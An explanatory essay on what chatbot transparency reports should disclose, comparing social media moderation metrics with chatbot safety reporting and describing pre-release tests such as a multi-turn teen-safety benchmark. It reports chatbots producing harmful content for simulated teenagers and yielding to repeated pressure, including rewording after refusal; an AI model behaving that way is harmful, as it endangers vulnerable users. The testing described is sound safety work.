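# What chatbot transparency reports should disclose about safety tests and responses to serious harm

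## What a chatbot transparency report is and why people ask for one

A chatbot transparency report is a report that a company publishes regularly, with figures on how its chatbot behaves and how the company enforces its rules. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 2010, when Google first published counts of government demands to remove content or hand over user information. Social media platforms took up the practice and later added figures on how they enforced their own rules.

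Conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are private. Some users write about killing themselves, try to obtain or upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or threaten to hurt someone. Outsiders cannot tell how many such conversations there are, how the chatbot responded, or whether anyone at the company acted, unless the company tells them. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both regularly published figures on only a few of these matters.

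A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to the public. OpenAI operates ChatGPT and also develops its underlying model. Many other operators use a model from an outside developer, so the operator and the developer each have part of the information a report would need.

### From training to an outside report

A company can act on a dangerous conversation at seven points, the first long before the conversation starts, and each point produces a different kind of number. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these points.

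1. Training. The developer chooses what the model learns from and which replies to encourage. OpenAI filters CSAM out of its training data, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), and trains its models to refuse instructions that would help someone commit violence. Before release the developer runs test conversations and calculates a failure rate, meaning the share of relevant cases in which the reply breaks a stated standard.
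2. The model's reply. A real user writes, and the model refuses, tries to calm the user, or gives a harmful answer. The number is again a failure rate, this time over real conversations.
3. A classifier. This is a separate automated model that labels messages or conversations, for example as showing suicidal intent. It produces a count of flags. To interpret that count a reader needs the classifier's recall (the share of true cases it catches) and its precision (the share of its flags that are true cases).
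4. A notice on screen. A crisis referral directs the user to a suicide hotline, text line or similar service. The company can count how many it displayed.
5. Human review. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. The company can report how many cases they opened and how many flags they upheld.
6. An account ban. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals.
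7. A report to someone outside. OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, and it notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Companies send CSAM reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

These numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose 1,000 users show real suicidal intent in one week. A classifier with 80% recall flags 800 of them, along with 400 people who were joking or writing fiction. All 1,200 see a hotline number. Reviewers open 100 cases, and the company alerts a parent in five cases. The company could truthfully publish 1,200, 100 or 5 as its self-harm figure, and a reader would still not know how many of the 1,000 got a harmful reply.

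Ban totals are especially easy to misread. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and almost eight times as many in the following six months. But it can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including use from a country where it does not offer its service, and it does not break down its published total by reason. The rise could equally reflect more dangerous use or a wave of bans unrelated to safety.

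### Documents that resemble a transparency report

When people say that AI companies already publish safety results, they most often mean system cards. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI keeps its system cards on its Deployment Safety Hub. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) also posted a similar document there, a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images, with sections on training data, evaluation and known limitations. Such a card accompanies a release, so someone who wants to know how the system performed over the next six months needs a different document.

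A published safety policy explains what the company intends to do. OpenAI's community safety statement describes when staff will contact the police, but not how often they have done so. Despite its name, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page is also a policy, because it lists the company's detection methods, from classifiers to user reports.

Threat-intelligence reports describe selected real events, usually organized misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers an OpenAI report on accounts the company had banned, including those of romance scammers and people behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Because the company chooses which cases to include, readers can't use them to calculate a rate of misuse.

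Outsiders compile incident databases by collecting news stories about harm involving AI. Researchers use databases such as the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization.

In July 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued voluntary guidelines for a "chatbot info card", a consumer label that it compares to a medical label. Operators use the card to answer four questions that users raised in interviews: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to their data, and how to report a problem. IMDA asks for at least one concrete statement for each question and rejects "we take safety seriously" as too vague. Operators may describe in words how they know their safeguards work and need not publish scores. A parent could find the age limit and the parental controls on such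 a card, but would probably not learn how often those controls fail. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google and Meta have indicated they will use the guidelines as a reference over the following twelve months. When a member of parliament asked in September whether disclosure might become mandatory for sensitive uses, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) made no commitment and named factors it would consider, such as the nature of the harms.

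### Counting from press reports

Outsiders could measure the harm without the companies' help if the news captured every serious case. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined this for self-harm. They looked at how often chatbots encouraged US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Then they searched both databases for matching cases from 2024 and 2025.

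The OECD monitor returned 8 matching items for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were repeat stories about the same event or the lawsuit that followed, and others were general articles about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases involved four counted harms.

The AI Incident Database was misleading in a different way. It held 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase. One of them recorded OpenAI's own figure for how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's disclosure looked like a large increase in harm.

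Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw counts depend on how readily people notice and report cases, how many people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. News-based databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. If a chatbot gives a bad reply to a suicidal user who survives and tells no one, journalists won't report it.

The researchers relied on company data for their own estimate. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also compared how often successive models gave desired and undesired replies. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of user numbers and market share, and estimated that there were about 4 million relevant US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots gave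 bad replies in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad replies rose while their share fell from 60% to about a third.

The estimate is rough. It assumes every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and it applies to all such conversations a failure rate that OpenAI measured on "challenging" ones, which probably makes the totals too high. The researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use is growing while harm per conversation is not. Even so, a few percentages from companies let the researchers estimate a rate that they could not estimate from 85 news items. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable percentage for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

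### The argument for publishing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for such reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. They open by asking how many people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and how often the answer is wrong. They also ask how many people try to generate child abuse images and how often they get past the filters, and they answer "We don't know" each time.

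Nobody outside the companies knows how often harms occur. The companies hold the logs and can estimate the rates from a small sample, so the argument is that they should publish those rates. For every category of harm, Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to define the harm, explain how they detect it, report how often it occurred in the period, and analyze whether their enforcement and safety filters work.

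When they wrote, the premise that little was known was almost indisputable. OpenAI's 0.15% figure has since weakened it somewhat, though it covers only one company and one kind of harm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that usage and impact after release were among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

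Companies hold logs only for chatbots that run on company servers. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company keeps a record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reporting is infeasible in that case, and would require it of services that host open models for others. They expect most people to prefer hosted versions but grant that sophisticated bad actors may not, so company logs will miss some of the people who make CSAM. Logs also cover only the conversation itself, so they can show that a user saw a hotline number but not whether the user called.

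Small random samples contain too few relevant conversations to measure rates precisely. If OpenAI's 0.15% also held for conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 15 relevant ones, and chance alone could easily move that count anywhere between 8 and 23. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, the company would need about 384 relevant conversations, which would require a sample of about 256,000. That is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it is a lot for people to read. Failure rates are even harder to estimate. If 8% of the replies in the relevant conversations were bad, the share Mengesha and colleagues assumed for ChatGPT in late 2025, the sample of 10,000 would contain about one bad reply.

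Narayanan and Kapoor propose that software screen the conversations first and human experts judge the ones it flags. Human review is necessary, they argue, because if software could recognize every harmful reply, the company could block them all and would have nothing to report. Screening makes the work manageable, but it has a drawback that the essay does not discuss. The estimate leaves out whatever the classifier misses, so a company with a poor classifier will publish a lower rate than a company with a good one. The company can correct for this by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag, though harmful replies are so rare that this sample also has to be large. The premise therefore holds for a company that publishes its classifier's recall, the share of harmful replies it catches, along with the rate.

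Narayanan and Kapoor expected resistance to publishing these reports, and they answer three objections. The first is that experts are expensive, especially across many languages. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI companies already push many of their costs onto others. The second is that usage data could help competitors, but they argue that the market is too concentrated anyway and that consumers would gain. The third is that a company that admits to handling harm badly risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. They reply that exposing poor performance is the purpose of the reports, and they hope that silence will eventually damage a company more than candor does.

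Companies have since become less willing to report voluntarily on their own practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share agreeing to submit such reports for the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if companies did not open up on their own, policymakers would have to make them.

The essay has a gap that has become more important since it was published. It sorts harmful outputs into those that help a user hurt others, those that mislead a user who trusts them too much, and those that are offensive in themselves and that nobody asked for. Harmful replies to a suicidal user fit none of these categories well, because the user means no harm to others and the danger may build up over a long conversation without any single false statement.

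### The 2024 proposal and what companies have adopted

In February 2024 Bommasani and colleagues, a group that included both Narayanan and Kapoor, turned the idea into a design. Their reports would cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. They drew six principles from the record of social media, three of which they found in existing reports:

- centralization: the company puts its information in one predictable place
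- structure: the report addresses set questions under set headings
- contextualization: the company explains what outsiders need to know to read a number correctly, such as what it counts as a "user"

The other three they found mostly missing:

- independent specification: someone other than the company decides what the report must include
- standardization: all companies use the same measures in the same form
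- methodologies: the company states how it calculated each figure

The missing principles are the ones that limit how a company can make itself look good. According to the proposal, a platform that chooses its own indicators can report only on matters that favor it.

The proposed contents are less suited to reporting on serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues took them from the 100 indicators that the Index then used. Wan and colleagues counted 32 indicators on the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor and computing power, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its distribution and use. A company could satisfy many of them without disclosing anything about users in crisis.

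Fourteen companies submitted reports for the Index's 2024 edition, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. In 2025 it fell to about 41, partly because the team had rewritten the indicators and made several harder to meet. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies have meanwhile built their own reporting pages. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated every six months, gives figures on banned accounts, appeals, reversed bans, government requests for data, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's page covers government requests and child safety. Each company gathers its figures in one place, but the two report them differently. Anthropic divides its NCMEC reports mainly by how it detected the material, while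 OpenAI gives the number of reports and the number of pieces of content. OpenAI also notes that it may file several reports about the same user or item, so its total does not show how many offenders there were.

Outside bodies set the questions for two other kinds of report. The first kind follows templates prescribed by the European Union's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under that law deals with ChatGPT Search, and Anthropic's covers only certain features of Claude.ai. An example of the second kind is OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing in which the company answers questions about how it classifies and manages risk.

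Neither company's recurring page gives a figure for conversations about suicide or threats of violence. Anthropic's hub links to a policy on suicide. On violence, OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

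## What social media moderation reports count, and how far chatbots can copy them

When OpenAI writes its first Community Safety Report, it can draw on the example of social media platforms, which for years have published figures on how they enforce their rules. Those figures describe posts that one user writes and many others can see. A chatbot company's own system writes the replies, and usually only one person reads them, so only some of the platforms' measures make sense for a chatbot.

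### The platforms' measures

Imagine a platform whose users publish 10,000 rule-breaking posts in three months. The platform removes 5,000 posts, of which 4,500 really broke the rules and 500 did not. It could publish these figures:

| Measure | Meaning | Imaginary platform |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Posts the platform took down | 5,000 |
| Proactive rate | Share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them | 4,750 of 5,000, or 95% |
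| User notices | Reports from users that a post is illegal or breaks the rules | 600, of which 250 led to a removal |
| Response time | Usually the median time between a notice and the decision | 6 hours |
| Appeals and reversals | Removals that users contested, and those the platform then undid | 400 appeals, 100 reversals (25%) |
| Precision | Share of removed posts that really broke the rules | 4,500 of 5,000, or 90% |
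| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed | 4,500 of 10,000, or 45% |
| Prevalence | Share of all views that landed on rule-breaking posts | 60,000 of 50 million, or 0.12% |

The proactive rate covers only posts that the platform removed, so it can be 95% even though the platform left 5,500 rule-breaking posts online. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its systems found 23.6% of the removed content before users did, and by 2021 the share was over 97%. Facebook (2021) warned that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". According to Meta's guide to the measure, *Proactive rate*, the rate can also fall because users get better at reporting.

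The number of reversals similarly understates the number of mistakes. The imaginary platform wrongly removed 500 posts but restored only 100, because the users who wrote the other 400 either didn't appeal or lost their appeals. Median response times don't show how long the slowest cases took. If a platform answers five notices after 1, 2, 6, 90 and 400 hours, the median is 6 hours.

A count of removals depends on what the company treats as one item. Under the rules in Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five items, one for the post and one for each photo. On Instagram, the same post counts as one. Meta leaves out posts that it blocks before they appear and posts that disappear only because it disabled the account.

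Meta estimates how often it wrongly removes posts by having people recheck a sample of removed posts against its rules, a method described in Meta's *Precision*. The company first published results in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

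Facebook has called prevalence, the share of views that land on violating content, its most important measure. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in 30 minutes. Facebook therefore samples views rather than posts, and people label what each sampled view showed. In an example from Meta's *Prevalence*, a rate of 0.18% to 0.20% means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views landed on violating content. When violations are very rare, Meta finds too few cases to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit. YouTube's violative view rate is a similar measure and is also based on sampled views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

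### Germany's fine against Facebook

Companies that report voluntarily choose what to count. Germany made some figures compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came fully into force at the start of 2018. The law gave large social networks 24 hours to delete manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint and up to seven days for less obvious cases. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months on how it handled them.

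The first reports differed enormously. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) gives these numbers for the first half of 2018:

| Network | Complaints | Posts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 (about 1,704 posts) | 362 |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 |

YouTube and Twitter put the NetzDG complaint form in their normal reporting menus, so users could open it directly from a post. Facebook put its form in the Help Center, separate from the normal button for reporting a post. Most people who complained about illegal posts on Facebook therefore used the normal button, and Facebook did not include those complaints in its report.

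In July 2019 the German Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. The office found the complaint form "too hidden" and held that a network with several complaint channels must count complaints from all of them. According to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019), Facebook said the law was unclear and planned to appeal.

By the end of May 2020, according to a German Bundestag document, the office had closed 583 proceedings under the law and imposed only one fine, which was not yet final. It had opened 32 proceedings over transparency reports on its own initiative. The journalists who compared the reports in the summer of 2018 noticed Facebook's low total straight away. They could do so only because several companies had to publish the same figure for the same period.

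### The European templates

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish transparency reports and to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. Since July 2025, the EU has prescribed a template for the reports, with fixed categories and a machine-readable format. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year. Their first reports on the template covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules*. For smaller services, the first full reporting cycle is the calendar year 2026.

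In 2026, Meta switched its voluntary enforcement report from quarterly to every six months to match the European schedule, an unplanned effect of the duty. The report still breaks the data down by quarter.

In March 2026 the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. They could also check a company's report against its individual decisions, because the DSA's database of those decisions uses the same categories as the reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made this check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, using all 630 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms had submitted for the reporting period.

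A platform's report and the database should contain the same decisions, but for several platforms the counts differed widely. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules, but the database held 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, against 690,000 in the database. X reported 20.9 million but had submitted none to the database. For actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat had more entries in the database (1.76 million) than in its report (2,961). Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest's counts of own-initiative actions differed by about 10% or less.

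Platforms also use the template to report how accurate their automated tools are. Facebook reported a recall of 52% and Instagram 73%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads. YouTube also reported 98.9% accuracy and 86% precision for its user-content tools. If these two figures and the 0.15% recall describe the same material, about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules and the tools caught about 16 of them. Accuracy is still near 99% because almost all items are harmless and the tools correctly leave them alone. YouTube may have calculated recall on some unusual basis, but a reader cannot tell from the number. Publishing the "accuracy" of a classifier for suicidal intent would be misleading for the same reason, since very few conversations involve it.

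User numbers were unreliable too. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, and said it had counted signed-in users. Trujillo and colleagues added businesses and tourists to the population and still found 1.65 reported YouTube users for every potential user. A chatbot company that reports harm as a share of its users needs a more reliable user count.

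Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible marks for its database entries and some of the highest for its report, and suspect that separate teams produce them. Their results show that a common template makes errors easier to find, but nobody had to fix those errors before publication. They recommend automatic checks on every file before a company may publish it, and clearer definitions of terms such as "automated". *Disarranged Harmonization* is the first study of the new templates, and it covers only six months, so some of the problems may occur only because the templates are new. Others are older, since *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already found that many platforms did not explain how they compiled their statistics.

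### Figures that change when safety does not

Removal counts can jump because of what users do. Meta's guide describes an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. After finding the link, Meta removes all 10 million posts and reports an enormous rise in removals, even though its systems have not improved and hardly anyone may have seen the spam. The proactive rate also rises.

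Counts also fall when a company changes its policy. In January 2025 Meta announced it would concentrate its automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. Spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Yet Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that the prevalence of violating content had stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas.

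Meta also said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. For example, if 90% of a platform's removals are correct and it cuts removals from 10 million to 5 million, its wrong removals fall from 1 million to 500,000, even though it is no more accurate. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore more useful than a count of mistakes.

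Prevalence is harder to distort, but it depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labeling. Prevalence also depends on the platform's rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube's violative view rate went up slightly when it tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025. The NZ Herald pointed out that YouTube could also lower the rate by judging fewer videos to be violations.

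A change in measurement method can look like progress. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and Meta credited large language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. Meta may be right, but to confirm it, readers would need figures for both quarters from the same method, or figures for one quarter from both methods.

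Meta and Google publish logs of their corrections, a practice chatbot companies could copy without adaptation. Google corrected YouTube's count of removed comments for one quarter of 2023 from 843 million to 894 million after finding bugs. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records several times when the company moved posts from "violent and graphic content" to "suicide and self-injury" after publishing the figures. Without the log, a researcher could mistake such a change for a rise in self-harm content.

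### Measures that carry over to chatbots

A social media platform mostly judges what its users post, while a chatbot company has to judge both the user's message and the reply its own system wrote. Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel, who sit on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, draw this contrast in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025).

Prevalence means something different for chatbots than for social media. Every view of a violating post is one that Meta failed to prevent, but a chatbot may respond well when a user mentions suicide. A chatbot report therefore needs to give both the prevalence of such conversations and the share in which the chatbot replied badly. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for signs of suicidal intent measures only prevalence.

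The unit of measurement also has to change for chatbots. Facebook can label one post and know what a million viewers saw, but a label on a chatbot's reply usually covers one reader. If 1,000 people each have a conversation with 20 replies, and ten of those conversations contain two harmful replies each, the company could report that 0.1% of replies were harmful or that 1% of conversations contained harmful replies. The second figure is closer to what users experienced. But it may still miss harm that builds up slowly, where the chatbot encourages a user's plan over many turns without any single reply breaking a rule. Reviewers have to judge the whole conversation to catch this kind of harm.

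Platforms offer little guidance on sampling private conversations, since Meta's prevalence figures leave out private messages on Messenger and Instagram. But they have more detailed written rules than chatbot companies, and reviewers need such rules to label samples consistently. Carozza and Nossel count roughly 80 pages of community standards for Meta's platforms, but just over three pages in the use policy for Meta's chatbot and about 1,000 words in OpenAI's guidelines. These usage policies mainly tell users what they may do. To report a failure rate, a company needs a public standard as detailed as the platforms' rules for what its chatbot may reply.

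Precision and recall apply almost unchanged to the classifiers that flag conversations. A company can also measure the precision of its account bans by having someone re-review a random sample, then publish the share that were correct, as Meta does for removed posts.

Anthropic's figures show why appeals can't replace that check. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that in the second half of 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or 4% of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic granted 11% of appeals. The increase could mean that it banned more people wrongly or that it judged appeals more generously. In both periods only about 3% of the banned accounts appealed, so the appeals provide little evidence about the other 97%. Many of those accounts may belong to spammers who opened new ones, and some to people who gave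 up.

Chatbot companies can report appeals only from users they have punished, because someone who received a harmful reply has no decision to appeal and can only complain.

### Complaints about a private conversation

Anyone who sees a social media post can report it, but usually only the user who received a chatbot's reply can report that reply. That user may have asked for the harmful content, or may be in a crisis and unable to fill in a form. If a company's classifiers flag 10,000 conversations and users report 20 others, the proactive rate, meaning the share the company found without a user report, is 99.8%. Because users report so few harmful replies, the rate would stay close to 100% even if the classifiers missed many of them, so it isn't a useful measure for chatbots.

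Complaint counts are still useful, but the company must define them carefully. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's complaint form for users in the European Union. Its researchers created an account for "Mimi", a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily comply, they sometimes added that the request was for a presentation. Its responses included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

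The next day the researchers picked the 20 most harmful replies and reported each one separately. They watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received only one answer, after seven days. It did not identify the report it concerned or offer any next step.

The test was small, with all 20 reports coming from one account, and CCDH itself decided which replies were harmful. The researchers could see only what arrived in their inbox, so OpenAI's staff may have read all the reports and acted on some without writing back. But a child who reports a dangerous reply would have the same limited view.

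In a transparency report, a company could accurately summarize these 20 reports with very different figures. It answered 5% of the reports, but 100% of the users who complained, because there was only one. The median response time was seven days for answered reports and more than two weeks for all 20. A useful transparency report would count every complaint, state how many the company answered within a fixed time, and say in how many cases reviewers agreed that the chatbot's reply was harmful.

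Facebook's German fine suggests that a chatbot company should also report complaints from every channel it offers. A chatbot may have a button for rating replies, a complaint form and a support address, and users will pick whichever they notice first. If the company counts complaints from only one channel, it can lower its total by making that channel hard to find.

Carozza and Nossel argue that chatbot users should be able to object to harmful or false content, get a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm. Publishing how many people asked for a human, and how long they waited, would show whether a company offers this in practice.

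### Replies that nobody can take down

Chatbot transparency reports have no real counterpart to the removal counts in social media reports. Removing a post protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but by the time a chatbot company discovers a harmful reply, the user has normally read it, and deleting the conversation does not help that user.

For chatbots, the nearest substitute is a count of refusals. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) asked whether companies should report how often their systems reject users' prompts, and why. This count would have the same weakness as Meta's spam figures. A user who rewords a request nine times may get nine refusals and then the harmful answer, and the company would report nine successes. Publishing the share of users who eventually got the harmful answer would be better.

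Chatbot companies also can't show that they have fixed a harmful reply as simply as a platform can block a malicious link. Meta can remove every present and future post that contains the link, but a chatbot composes a new reply each time, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A chatbot company therefore has to repeat the prompt many times and report how often the model fails. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, about two out of three tests with 20 repeats will find no failure.

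*Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard, 2024) suggests that AI models might be easier to compare than social media platforms because they resemble one another more. The reporting template under the EU's Digital Services Act is a poor starting point for chatbots, though, because it is built around the work of a platform. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its detection systems and the web addresses that its search provider blocks at its direction. ChatGPT, which *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026) reports was designated a very large search engine, faces the Act's strictest duties from January 2027. OpenAI lists the subjects of its own report as government orders, user notices, complaints, automated tools and human moderators, none of which covers how often ChatGPT itself gives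 a harmful reply.

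## Safety test results from before release

Before releasing a chatbot, a company can measure how often it gives harmful replies. But two testers can get very different rates from the same model, so readers also need to know how the company ran the test.

### Building a test

The simplest test gives the model a list of prompts and measures the share of replies that meet the company's standard. For self-harm, Anthropic writes three kinds of prompts: requests with a clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking for methods; harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention; and ambiguous ones, such as fiction or indirect signs of distress. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, replied appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk requests and refused only 0.075% of the harmless ones. The refusal rate matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the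 clear-risk requests.

Testers also run multi-turn tests, because a single reply is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. They write a scenario that fixes who the user is, what they want and what they will reveal. Either a script supplies the user's messages, or a second AI model plays the user and responds to what the chatbot writes. The conversation runs for a set number of turns. A person, or a third AI model known as a judge, then grades the transcript against a written pass standard, and the testers combine the grades into a score.

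Each of these choices can move the score. A company that publishes one should therefore disclose:

- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the test
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation
- whether the testers used the public app or the bare model
- how they chose the cases, including the languages
- the pass standard, who graded the replies and how well the graders agreed
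- the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, and any conversations the testers left out
- results with the safeguards around the model switched off and switched on
- the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated users aged 13 to 17. The test came from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, and was published in November 2026.

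Twelve American clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, some based on real cases and some invented but plausible, and a second clinician reviewed each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager. It was given an opening message and a list of facts to reveal at certain points, but it wrote each later message in response to the chatbot, for up to 20 exchanges. When a conversation reached a turning point, the researchers copied it and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot refused a request, for example, the teenager accepted the refusal in one copy, reworded the request in another and used emotional pressure in a third. This produced 983 versions of the 106 scenarios.

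The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the conversations on 22 criteria. Fourteen are about immediate dangers such as suicide, abuse and violence, six about medical and therapeutic limits, and two about the teenager's relationship with the chatbot. The judge decided whether each criterion applied and, if it did, marked the chatbot's handling as a pass or a fail. Most criteria also allowed a partial pass.

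The researchers ran the test once with no system prompt and once with a "teen-aware" prompt. This prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence.

| Failure rate | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, all chatbots | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
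| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Best chatbot | 14.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 7.5% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| Worst chatbot | 62.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 43.6% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |

The prompt greatly reduced behavior that it explicitly discouraged. It did not help the chatbots notice a suicide risk that the teenager only hinted at, and with or without the prompt, they failed to respond properly in close to 75% of the cases where self-harm came up. A company that published only the fall from 43.3% to 24.9% would hide these failures.

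Even the large improvements depend on what counts as a pass. With the teen-aware prompt, the chatbots failed on emotional dependence in 15% of cases, but in another 67% they only partly met the criterion. Counting partial passes as failures would raise the failure rate to 82%.

The transcripts show why a test needs several turns. In one, a simulated 16-year-old described nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked whether this was PTSD. Claude Sonnet 5.5 said it couldn't diagnose anyone. The teenager kept asking and complained of being sent away, and several messages later the chatbot said PTSD was likely. A test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded a pass. Across the 18 chatbots, pushing back raised the failure rate for mental-health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the teen-aware prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

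Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Under this rule, a chatbot that fails 10% of the time in each of nine versions, independently, would fail 61% of scenarios. In the conversations that split when the chatbot offered help, the failure rate without the teen-aware prompt was 19.9% if the teenager accepted and 23.7% if the teenager declined. The worst-version rate is a reasonable way to test whether a safeguard works for different users, but a report that uses it must also give the share of conversations that failed.

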